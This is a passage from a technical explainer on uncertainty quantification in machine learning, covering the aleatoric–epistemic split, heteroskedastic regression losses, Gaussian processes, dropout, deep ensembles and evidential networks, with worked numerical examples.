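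Even if the label is a choice, a wrong choice can do harm. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's main reason is that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on one another. Suppose two cables hold up a walkway, either can carry it alone, and each has a 10% chance of snapping in a severe storm. If the cables snap independently, both snap in 1% of such storms. But suppose both came from one batch of steel, which is equally likely to be sound, with no risk of snapping, or weak, with a 20% risk for each cable. Each cable still has a 10% chance of snapping, but the chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. An analyst who treats the quality of the steel as independent noise in each cable underestimates the risk of collapse by half, whether or not they choose to test the steel.

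### Ignorance that more of the same data can't remove

In the examples so far, the definition fails because somebody changes the features or the model. Young's June 2026 paper gives an example in which the definition fails even though both stay fixed and the model is correct.

Young's construction has two regions of inputs, which two coins can represent. The first coin is fair. The second is the two-headed or two-tailed coin from the previous section, and a hidden bit J records which. The forecaster knows all of this except J. Her training data contains only tosses of the first coin, but she has to predict a toss of the second.

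1. The first coin behaves the same way whatever J is, so its tosses carry no information about J. After ten tosses or ten million, she still considers both values equally likely.
2. Her uncertainty about the second coin therefore stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats, all of it ignorance, just as it was before any toss.
3. A single toss of the second coin reveals J, and her ignorance drops to zero.

Similarly, if some unknown fact about a drug matters only in children, a trial that enrols only adults won't show how children will respond, however large it is.

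The result also holds when the second coin is only biased, landing heads either nine times in ten or once in ten. Tossing the first coin leaves the forecaster's ignorance at 0.368 nats, no matter how many times it is tossed. Tossing the second coin reduces that ignorance, on average, to 0.146 nats after one toss, 0.083 after two and 0.041 after three, and Young proves that it keeps shrinking roughly geometrically.

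The forecaster can also remain ignorant about the second coin when a small share of the training tosses are of that coin. Her ignorance eventually disappears, but the number of tosses she needs grows in inverse proportion to that share. If she can observe only a limited number of tosses, rare data can be nearly as bad as missing data. For example, if one toss in a thousand is of the second coin, there is a 61% chance that she won't have seen any after 500 tosses.

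Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how someone can collect data, and replaces the usual two categories with three:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** would remain for someone who knew the hidden facts.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with more data from the same source, like ignorance about the bias of a coin that someone can go on tossing.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source, like ignorance about the second coin.

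The paper also proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts the standard definition, which is the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. For the two-headed or two-tailed coin, the measure makes all 0.693 nats epistemic and none aleatoric. But these never vanish, so under the definition they can't be epistemic, and if there are only two categories they must be aleatoric. A researcher therefore has to classify the uncertainty as aleatoric even though a single observation would eliminate it, or as epistemic even though no amount of training data would reduce it.

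One counterexample is enough to prove this, because both commitments are supposed to hold in every case, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Young credits a 2023 survey by Baan and colleagues with the underlying idea that where an uncertainty comes from is a separate matter from whether it is reducible.

Standard checks don't detect this kind of ignorance. Forecasts of 50% for many such second coins would be calibrated, as they were for the jar of bent coins. Young also proves that an ensemble's members can come to agree completely while the ignorance remains.

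### When data raise the epistemic figure

How much ignorance would a particular observation remove? Young derives an exact formula. Let Y be the outcome to predict and Z the new observation, and take the existing data as given. Averaged over the possible results, the fall in the mutual information between J and Y is

fall in ignorance = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term measures how much the forecaster would learn about J from Z. The second measures how much she would learn about J from Z if she already knew Y. For a toss of the two-headed or two-tailed coin, the first term is 0.693 nats. The second is zero because she would already know J from Y, so the toss removes all 0.693 nats.

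The second term matters when some hidden facts are irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose the forecaster also doesn't know the year the coin was minted, and the year doesn't affect how it lands. Reading the date gives her information, but it gives her the same amount if she already knows Y, so the two terms cancel. A score such as BALD, which rewards information about the model's parameters, includes only the first term and could lead a system to collect such facts.

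If the available data carry no information about J, the first term is zero and ignorance can't fall. It stays level for the two coins because they are unconnected. It can rise only if the new data bear on the outcome in some other way. In Young's simplest example, J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows whether they match. Knowing J would not help predict Y before the reading but would determine Y after it, so the reading raises ignorance from zero to 0.693 nats.

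The forecaster's total uncertainty is the same before and after the reading, because she gives Y a 50% chance both times. But 0.693 nats of it were noise before the reading and are ignorance after it. More data can't raise total uncertainty on average, so any average rise in ignorance comes with at least an equal fall in noise.

Young found a smaller rise in a simulation with two families of random smooth curves. The families behaved identically for inputs between −3 and 3 but had different amplitudes beyond that range, and the task was to predict a curve's value at 4. As the number of observed points between −3 and 3 grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term rose by a quarter, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The points gave no information about which family the curve came from, but they narrowed each family's prediction at 4, so the two predictions overlapped less and the choice of family mattered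 more. The size of the effect depends on what counts as ignorance. Here J is only the choice of family, so uncertainty about the curve itself counts as aleatoric, though many researchers wouldn't classify it that way.

These results suggest a test. If the epistemic term falls significantly as data from the same source accumulate, those data must carry some information about J. In Young's simulations the test gave the right answer in all 20 runs, ten in which the data were informative about J and ten in which they weren't. A term that stays level doesn't show that the data are uninformative, since epistemic uncertainty may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs an accurate value for the mutual information, which is seldom available unless the designer knows the full set of possible models, as in a simulation.

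### Whether two categories are enough

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the two categories are too limited for systems that hold open-ended conversations. They make the general case in the ICLR Blogposts article. Researchers have given each term contradictory definitions, they disagree about where to put a model's bias, and estimates of the two kinds tend to rise and fall together in practice. Baan and colleagues list eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, and the article argues that none fits neatly into either category. It recommends starting from the task, such as deciding when a system should decline to answer, and choosing the estimate that works best for it.

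The article also makes a weaker argument, quoting Gruber and colleagues' finding that total uncertainty doesn't split into a sum even for a simple linear model. That finding concerns the width of a prediction interval, and widths don't add. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the estimation error has one of 4, their combined standard deviation is 5, but their variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25. The sum fails because uncertainty is measured as a width instead of a variance, which is no reason to abandon the distinction.

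Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the two categories in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). Sale and Hüllermeier had earlier joined Wimmer in criticising mutual information as a measure of uncertainty. As Alamri and colleagues summarise the defence, what counts as reducible depends on a stated set-up, which specifies whether the data, the features or the type of model may change. The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. Sale and his co-authors regard the alleged failures of the dichotomy as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

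The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the boundary depends on the set-up, and Kirchhof and his co-authors want to keep the terms as long as researchers define them each time. Defenders can also account for Young's coins by saying that uncertainty about the second coin is aleatoric if the set-up allows tosses of only the first, and epistemic if it allows tosses of both. But in the first set-up the standard measure, mutual information, still gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, so a defender who calls the uncertainty aleatoric has to give up that measure there.

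A simpler reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. One toss of the second coin would remove the forecaster's ignorance, so that ignorance counts as epistemic and the contradiction disappears. Young accepts this but objects that, with no limit on the kind of data, the definition merely repeats the measure. The definition may also be too broad, because if a video of the coin in flight counts as data, much of the uncertainty about an ordinary toss becomes reducible too, leaving little to call noise. To avoid that, a defender has to say which data count, perhaps allowing tosses of any coin but no new measurements of the toss itself, which means accepting Young's claim that reducibility depends on how someone can collect data.

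Young also concedes that few researchers would defend the strict definition, but argues that their methods rely on it. Some systems respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more examples from the usual source. Researchers often validate an estimate of ignorance by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and a 2020 method by Amini and colleagues builds this shrinkage into its formula. These practices are reasonable when a system will face the same kinds of cases it trained on, since more of the same data usually reduces ignorance about them. They fail for cases outside that range, where engineers most need a warning. Engineers can't tell from a single epistemic score whether those cases call for more of the same data or different data.

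## Estimating the noise from few observations

A coin's probability of landing heads determines how noisy its flips are, but the mean of a numerical outcome usually doesn't determine its noise. A courier may know that a trip takes 40 minutes on average without knowing whether trips usually differ from that by 2 minutes or by 20. A system that predicts trip times has to learn both the mean and the noise from the same data, and when there is little data, an error in one causes an error in the other.

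### A network with two outputs

The noise often depends on the input as well. Trips at night might vary by a minute or two, and trips at rush hour by half an hour. Statisticians call such noise heteroskedastic. In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed what became the standard way for a neural network to learn it. For each input x, the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together describe a normal distribution of outcomes. The developer trains the network to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible, which means minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one observation y, this loss is, up to a constant,

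L = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so it falls if the prediction improves or the variance rises. The first term grows with the variance, which stops the network from treating every error as noise. Suppose a trip takes 2 minutes longer than predicted. The loss is 2.00 if the variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4, and 1.51 if it is 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. For many trips with the same input, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error.

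The training data contain outcomes but no noise levels, so the network can learn the noise only from its own prediction errors. The average size of these errors matches the noise only if the network predicts the mean correctly.

### Estimates that are too small

Suppose three trips on one route took 9, 10 and 11 minutes. The loss is lowest at a mean of 10 and a variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. This maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is too small on average, because no other number is as close to the three measurements, in squared distance, as their own mean. The true mean is almost certainly a little different, and the squared distances from it are larger. For n measurements with sample mean ȳ and true mean μ,

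Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − n(ȳ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is σ², since a sample mean has a variance of σ²/n. Their difference is (n − 1)σ², so dividing by n gives an expected estimate of (n − 1)/n times the true variance, which is 99% for a hundred measurements, two thirds for three, and zero for one. Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias and gives an estimated variance of 1 for the three trips.

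In *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (1996), Bishop and Qazaz explained that the bias arises because the fitted mean absorbs some of the noise. A flexible curve absorbs more than a single average. When a curve with p adjustable coefficients is fitted to n points by least squares and the noise is constant, the estimated variance is on average (n − p)/n times the true variance. With five coefficients and ten points, it is on average half the true variance.

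Bishop and Qazaz tested a similar case in which the noise varied. They drew 100 datasets of ten points each from a sine curve, used five coefficients for the mean and five for the noise, and scored each fitted model on the other 99 datasets. Maximum likelihood gave an average log-likelihood of −17.1 per point (higher is better), excluding the worst cases, in which the curve passed so close to a point that the estimated noise there was almost zero. When they instead averaged over all plausible curves before estimating the noise, the score rose to −1.38. For a single unknown mean, the same averaging gives the n − 1 divisor in the sample variance.

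A large modern network can pass through every training point. The errors then vanish and only the ½ ln σ² term of the loss is left, which falls without limit as the variance shrinks. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They trained networks to predict people's ages from photographs, and the standard loss on new faces averaged 27.4. Multiplying every variance by a single constant, chosen on faces held out from training, lowered the loss to 3.37. For one property of molecules, it fell from 281 to −1.94. Since a single constant reduced the loss so much, the networks had evidently learned something about where the noise was larger, but had the scale badly wrong.

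The damage was slight on two tabular datasets, one of house prices and one of songs' release years. Jordahn and colleagues think this is because they stopped training on those datasets before the networks fitted the data exactly.

### Errors that count as noise

The same loss can also make the noise estimate far too large. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace this to the way the loss corrects the mean. The size of each correction depends on the gradient

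∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

Suppose a partly trained network is off by 0.3 in one region and by 0.01 in another, and its predicted variance equals the squared error in each. With squared error alone, the gradient with respect to the prediction would be 30 times larger in the badly predicted region. Dividing by the variance reverses this, giving 0.3/0.09 ≈ 3.3 in the badly predicted region and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the other. Training then mostly refines what the network already predicts well, and the badly predicted region keeps its large variance. Seitzer and colleagues call this effect "rich get richer".

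Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). With squared error, a network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates and modeled the error as noise. In a simulated task of predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it, the Gaussian loss led the network to neglect a group of difficult examples. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important to predict correctly because they captured the physical interactions.

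The sine curve had plenty of data, so the failure there came from the training process. Scarce data add another problem, because a wiggly curve with no noise and a flat line with a lot of noise may both be reasonable accounts of the same few points. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted function simple, decides between them. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) trained many networks with different penalties on the mean and on the noise. With a weak penalty on the mean, the fitted curve went through the points and the estimated noise vanished. With a stronger one, the curve was flat and all the variation counted as noise. The change from one to the other was often abrupt. A developer who adjusts a training setting can therefore change the estimate from nearly all signal to nearly all noise on the same data.

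The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not reveal that a noise estimate is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of mean-variance networks on a function that oscillates rapidly where there is almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations and estimated substantial noise there. Their predictions were also similar to one another, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where their errors were largest.

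### Proposed repairs

Seitzer and colleagues' β-NLL loss multiplies each example's original loss by σ^(2β), held constant during each update. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 corrects the mean exactly as squared error would. They recommend starting at 0.5, which cut the typical error in the moving-object task from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

Another method, Faithful, trains the mean on squared error alone and prevents the variance from influencing the layers that the two outputs share. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to collect, still uses both methods as baselines. The drawback of Faithful is that the shared layers may keep only information that helps predict the mean. For example, if the average trip time depends on distance and its variability depends on the hour, the network may discard the hour.

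In a third approach, the network outputs the mean divided by the variance, and the negative inverse of the variance, instead of the mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach because it makes training more stable. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that it can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

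These three methods change how the network trains but add no information about the noise, which is what small datasets lack. On a small dataset of yacht hull resistance, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had a typical error of 2.35, compared with 1.22 for the original loss and 0.65 for the best method that put a prior on the variance. Seitzer and colleagues think such priors help by limiting overfitting, though the priors take more computation.

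Wong-Toi and colleagues keep the original loss and tune the two penalties together, so a developer only has to search along one line of settings instead of a grid. On concrete-strength data, their squared error was 0.11, against 14.99 for β-NLL. On house prices, their error was 1.22, which is worse than always guessing the average, since that would score about 1 on their standardised data.

Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data, extending an idea from Nix and Weigend. On the photographs, this method scored 3.25, compared with 3.43 for a single constant variance. For one molecular property, fitting the variance on 200 held-out molecules beat networks that learned the mean and variance together. But the network had already learned the mean from about 100,000 other molecules, so we can't expect the same result with only 200 examples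 in total.

Jordahn and colleagues also did not run into the training failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. On the photographs, networks trained with the Gaussian loss were off by 4.86 years on average, and networks trained on squared error by 4.88. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers stopped training too early because they monitored the likelihood and not the accuracy of the mean. Stopping too early may explain some of the earlier results, but not the failure on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were too few.

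Held-out data also give a biased estimate of the noise, because errors on new cases include the error in the estimated mean. The squared gap between a fourth trip and the mean of the first three is σ² + σ²/3 on average, which overstates the noise variance by a third. Squared errors on the three training trips understate it by the same amount. The held-out figure is correct for total uncertainty, but a network that outputs it as σ² counts some epistemic uncertainty as noise.

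### What three measurements leave open

The three trips of 9, 10 and 11 minutes have a mean of 10 and, with the n − 1 correction, a standard deviation of 1. Someone who treats these as the true mean and standard deviation will predict with 95% confidence that the next trip will take between 8.04 and 11.96 minutes. If trip times are normally distributed, intervals calculated this way from three trips contain the next trip time only about 77% of the time.

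The interval needs two corrections. The mean is uncertain, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/3 and widens the interval to ±2.26 minutes. The standard deviation is also uncertain, so the multiplier 1.96 becomes 4.30, from Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The interval is then ±4.97 minutes, which runs from about 5 to 15 minutes. Most of the widening comes from not knowing how large the noise is. The same calculation gives a half-width of 2.37 standard deviations for ten measurements and 2.08 for thirty.

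The estimates of the true mean and the noise depend on each other. If the true mean is 10, the average squared deviation of the three trips is 0.67, but if it is 12, the average is 4.67. The estimate of the noise therefore depends on the assumed mean. The amount of noise, in turn, determines how far the true mean is likely to be from the sample mean of 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the sample mean is within about 0.6 minutes of the true mean 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 minutes, that range grows to about 3.4 minutes.

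One measurement is not enough to separate the mean from the noise. If a single trip takes 10 minutes, the mean could be 10 minutes with no noise, or 20 minutes with a lot of noise. Many datasets have only one outcome for each input, so estimating both with a network relies on the assumption that similar inputs have similar means and similar noise. Measuring the same input repeatedly reduces the need for that assumption.

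The general form of this interval is the one behind the claim by Gruber and colleagues that total uncertainty has no additive split. For a linear model and a new input x₀, it is

x₀′β̂ ± t · σ̂ · √(1 + x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀)

Here β̂ is the vector of fitted coefficients, X is the matrix of training inputs, σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and t is the multiplier from Student's distribution. Under the root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new outcome, and the other term accounts for error in the fitted line. This error grows as x₀ moves away from the centre of the training data. For the three trips, the other term is 1/3.

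Using variances instead of widths restores the sum only if the noise level is known. When it is unknown, the uncertainty about it has no separate term in the formula but enlarges the other two, because t² multiplies both. For the three trips, the squared half-width is 18.5 × (1 + 1/3), compared with 3.84 × (1 + 1/3) if the standard deviation were known to be 1.

In such cases, the two parts of the variance split still sum to the total variance, but the noise part includes uncertainty about the noise level. Suppose four trips have a sample variance of 1, and the forecaster starts from the usual vague prior on the mean and variance. Her noise figure is 3 and her ignorance figure is 0.75. The noise figure is three times the sample variance because she averages over possible variances, including some very large ones that she can't rule out after four trips. After ten trips with the same sample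 variance, the figures are 1.29 and 0.13. After only three trips, both are infinite.

Unlike the variance decomposition, the entropy decomposition counts uncertainty about the noise level as epistemic. Suppose two equally weighted models predict the same mean, but one gives a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9. The variance decomposition gives an aleatoric variance of 5 and no epistemic uncertainty, because the means agree. In the entropy decomposition, the epistemic term is mutual information, which is above zero because finding out which model is right would improve the forecast.

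## Estimating ignorance from a single dataset

A system can roughly check an estimate of the noise against its own prediction errors, but it has no such check for its ignorance. Flipping a coin, for example, produces a sample of heads and tails, but the coin has only one bias, so nobody can collect a sample of the biases it might have had. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that epistemic uncertainty, unlike noise, has no true value that a learner could recover from the data. It depends partly on what the learner assumed beforehand. With neural networks, that assumption is often a by-product of the network's design and training.

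### Gaussian processes

Some models allow an exact calculation. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves, defined by a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's heights at two inputs. The covariance usually shrinks as the inputs get further apart. After n noisy observations, the ignorance about the curve's height at a new input x is

Var(f(x)) = k(x, x) − k(x)′ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

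Here k(x) lists the covariances between the new input and the observed ones, K contains the covariances among the observed inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the ignorance before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

Suppose the first term is 1, the noise variance is 0.04, and there is a single observation. With a common bell-shaped kernel of length scale 1, the ignorance is 0.04 at the observed input, 0.65 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. If the developer expects smoother curves and sets the length scale to 3, the last two figures fall to 0.14 and 0.38. The developer can't tell from one observation which length scale is right.

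The formula also doesn't contain the observed outcomes. Even if they differ greatly from the predictions, the estimated ignorance stays the same unless the developer revises the kernel or the noise level. With the standard calculation, ten times as many observations take about a thousand times as much computation.

### Uncertain weights, certain predictions

For a neural network, the posterior is a belief about the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Uncertainty about the weights need not make the predictions uncertain. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the data show that ab is 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and more data would not settle which, because every pair with that product makes the same predictions.

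*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) works out what remains uncertain in networks with one hidden layer. A prior that favours small weights fixes the sizes of two multiplied weights, which removes the ambiguity between, for example, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. But any two hidden units can still swap places, and if the network has more units than it needs, one unit's contribution can be split among several in any proportion. In simulations with 64 to 16,384 examples, the predictions converged to the true function while the variance of the weights stayed level.

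This ignorance doesn't harm forecasts, though more data can't remove it. Rügamer concludes that measuring uncertainty in the predictions, not the weights, largely avoids the problem. It still matters for methods that use the weights directly, such as some networks that learn tasks in sequence and protect the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that the leftover variance distorted the estimates of which weights mattered, and so restricted later learning too much.

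### Dropout at prediction time

Developers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step to limit overfitting. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. The system passes the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of ignorance. The method needs only one trained network, and Gal and Ghahramani justified it as an approximation to sampling from the posterior.

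In dropout, the share of units to switch off is usually a fixed setting. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that, with a fixed share, copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the spread of predictions unchanged, if the penalty on the weights stays the same.

Suppose a network learns the average length of a trip by adding up the outputs of 100 units. Each unit is off half the time, and its output is doubled when it is on. If the recorded trips average 10 minutes, the squared error is lowest when the network's answers average 9.9 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.99. These values are the same after one trip as after a million, whereas the spread of a real posterior would shrink almost to nothing.

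Osband and colleagues call their result somewhat contrived because new examples are rarely exact copies of old ones. The spread can fall as a network fits more varied data, but there is no guarantee that it falls at the right rate. A later variant adjusts the dropout rate to the data, which improves the approximation in the long run but doesn't provide that guarantee either.

### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised deep ensembles in 2017. The M networks usually start training from different random weights. If network m predicts a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x), the two estimates are

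noise(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x)

ignorance(x) = (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

where μ̄(x) is the average of the means. Suppose three networks predict that a trip will take 38, 40 and 42 minutes, with variances of 20, 25 and 30. The noise is 25, the average of the variances, and the ignorance is 2.67, the variance of the means. For classes such as cat and dog, developers usually use the entropy split instead.

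Both splits treat the networks as samples from the posterior. But if the networks differ only in their starting weights, the spread of their predictions measures how much the result of training varies, which isn't necessarily how much uncertainty the data leave.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that estimates of ignorance could be lowest where ignorance should be highest. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, using training sets that ranged from a few photographs to the whole collection. With fewer than about a thousand photographs, the estimated ignorance rose as the training set grew. In a second experiment they also varied the size of the networks, and the estimate was low for large networks trained on few photographs. Estimates made with dropout showed a similar pattern.

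The large networks were no less accurate than the small ones, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The estimate also failed to identify unfamiliar inputs. For large networks trained on little data, it was lower on average for pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than for the kinds of photograph used in training.

In a follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues proposed two requirements: estimated ignorance should fall when the dataset grows and rise when the model becomes more flexible. They counted how often the estimates moved in the required direction from one dataset or model size to the next.

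| Change and dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data: handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More data: house numbers | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| More data: photographs | 77% | 42% | 98% |
| Smaller model: handwritten digits | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Smaller model: house numbers | 0% | 17% | 98% |
| Smaller model: photographs | 12% | 15% | 100% |

A proof by Fellaji and colleagues supports the first requirement. If the posterior is exact and outcomes are independent once the parameters are known, as tosses are once the bias is known, mutual information can't rise on average as data arrive. Young's examples of rising ignorance break the independence condition. Given their proof, Fellaji and colleagues blame the failures on a poor approximation to the posterior. Networks trained on very little data may all give every class nearly the same probability. Because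 they agree, the formula counts almost all of their uncertainty as noise.

The second requirement is less well supported. It holds for simple linear models, but Fellaji and colleagues have no comparable proof for neural networks. Rügamer's result also shows that extra weights need not add uncertainty to the predictions once the data determine the function. When data are too few to do that, a fall in the estimate is more suspicious.

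The last column of the table shows results for the proposed remedy, the conflictual ensemble. Each network is pushed slightly toward a different class, as if the developer had added one fake example of that class for every 20 real ones. On the photographs, this also improved detection of unfamiliar pictures from 69% to 74%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the digits, detection fell from 88% to 86%.

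But the number of fake examples grows with the dataset, so their influence never shrinks. For a coin that lands heads half the time, one network would predict 52.4% heads and the other 47.6%, no matter how many tosses they were trained on. This gap is too small after two tosses and too large after about 440.

### Why disagreement disappears

Averaging is one possible cause. Suppose different networks' estimates for a scan have a variance of 0.08, like those of the five networks whose estimated probabilities of a tumour ran from 0.1 to 0.9. If a developer groups such networks into ensembles of eight and compares only the ensembles' averages, the variance falls to 0.01. The networks inside each ensemble still disagree, but comparing the averages doesn't measure that disagreement.

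Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles. Making the ensembles larger lowered the mutual information between them and made that measure worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. He suggests that something similar happens inside a single wide network, whose layers average over many units. Separately trained wide networks would then agree even though their inner parts differ.

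To test the idea, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten smaller networks inside it, and found ten that disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. But the search favoured small networks that differed from each other, so their disagreement is only weak evidence that averaging had hidden it. Kirsch says other explanations are possible. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower estimated ignorance but were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, so a collapse in the estimate doesn't always ruin its ranking of cases.

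Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes a case where successful training removes the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. It uses the coin that lands heads either nine times in ten or once in ten. Tosses of the other coin leave the forecaster's ignorance at 0.368 nats. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated versions of this problem, scoring each forecast by the log-probability it gave to the outcome. The ensemble's estimate of ignorance was 0.231 nats near the start of training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training.

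All eight networks converged on 50% heads, the best forecast when the direction of the coin's bias is unknown, so their predictions no longer differed. For the ensemble to show 0.368 nats, about half the networks would have had to predict 90% heads and the rest 10%, and each of those predictions would have scored worse than a forecast of 50%. Even the early figure of 0.231 came from the random starting weights and had no connection with the coin.

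The result applies to networks that train on many simulated problems, including the kind of case they will later have to predict. An ensemble trained once on a single dataset may have no information about some inputs, and Young finds a different fault in its predictions for them. Suppose each member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the errors. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each member therefore predicts its initial value of w₂.

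The disagreement at that input is simply the variance of the starting weights, α², which is a setting the developer chooses. If α is 0.1 the estimate of ignorance is 0.01, and if α is 1 it is 1. For linear models with more weights than examples and no noise, Young proves the general formula:

ensemble variance at x = α² × ‖the part of x that the training inputs don't cover‖²

If the prior gives each weight a variance of τ², the exact posterior variance is the same expression with τ² in place of α². The ensemble's estimate is therefore (α/τ)² times the exact value, so starting weights with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation make the estimate a hundred times too small. In tests with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula's median error was 1.9%.

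Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than ignorance. That is too strong in this linear case, because the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does and gets only the scale wrong. The ranking may be enough for picking the most unfamiliar cases, but comparing ignorance with noise or a fixed threshold requires the correct scale.

The formula also counts against one of Kirsch's supporting arguments, which he calls speculative. He cites the theory of infinitely wide networks to argue that all random initializations lead to the same trained function. This is true only if the networks' outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, the trained networks keep some of their initial differences wherever the data don't remove them.

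### When an ensemble does sample the posterior

Osband and colleagues give conditions under which each member of an ensemble is an exact sample from the posterior. The model must be linear in its weights, the noise must be normal with a known variance σ², and the prior on each weight must be normal with a known variance τ². The developer then trains each member as follows:

1. Add fresh random noise of variance σ² to every observed outcome.
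2. Draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior.
3. Find the weights θ that minimise the squared error on the altered outcomes plus (σ²/τ²)‖θ − θ̃‖², a penalty for moving away from θ̃.

Suppose a single measurement of an unknown quantity gives 4, with a noise variance of 1, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The posterior then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. Each ensemble member's estimate is the average of its altered measurement and its own draw from the prior, so the estimates have a mean of 2 and a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, matching the posterior. Leaving out either the added noise or the random draws from the prior reduces the variance to 0.25, and leaving out both makes all the members identical.

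An ordinary deep ensemble has neither ingredient, except to the extent that its random initial weights act as draws from a prior. In Young's noiseless linear models, the weights act exactly as such draws when α equals τ, and the ensemble is then correct.

Osband and colleagues extend the method to neural networks with randomised prior functions. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks, a trainable one and one whose random weights stay fixed. Training fits the sum to a noisy or resampled copy of the data. Where there are data, the trainable network can learn to compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. Elsewhere it has no data to learn from, so the fixed networks tend to keep the members' predictions apart. Because the fixed network supplies the prior, the trainable network's starting weights no longer have to.

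The method is exact only for the linear case, and the developer still has to decide how large the fixed networks' outputs should be. It also wouldn't prevent the collapse in Young's coin problem. Training in that problem determines the best forecast for the toss being predicted, so the trainable network would learn to cancel the fixed one.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly, which avoids training several networks. For a coin, it outputs two numbers, a and b, that define a belief about the coin's bias. The forecast is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means less ignorance.

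The difficulty is finding a loss that teaches the network the right total. A common choice is to average an ordinary loss over the belief. If y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the belief about the bias has mean m, the average squared error is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var(θ)

Any spread in the belief therefore adds to the loss. After one head and one tail, complete certainty that the coin is fair gives the lowest loss, and the same is true after a million tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens for every loss of this type under which the average forecast does at least as well as a forecast drawn at random from the belief. The usual losses meet this condition.

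Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a uniform belief, with a weight λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the belief that minimises a broad class of such losses. For a coin that lands heads with frequency f, it has

a = 1 + f/λ and b = 1 + (1 − f)/λ

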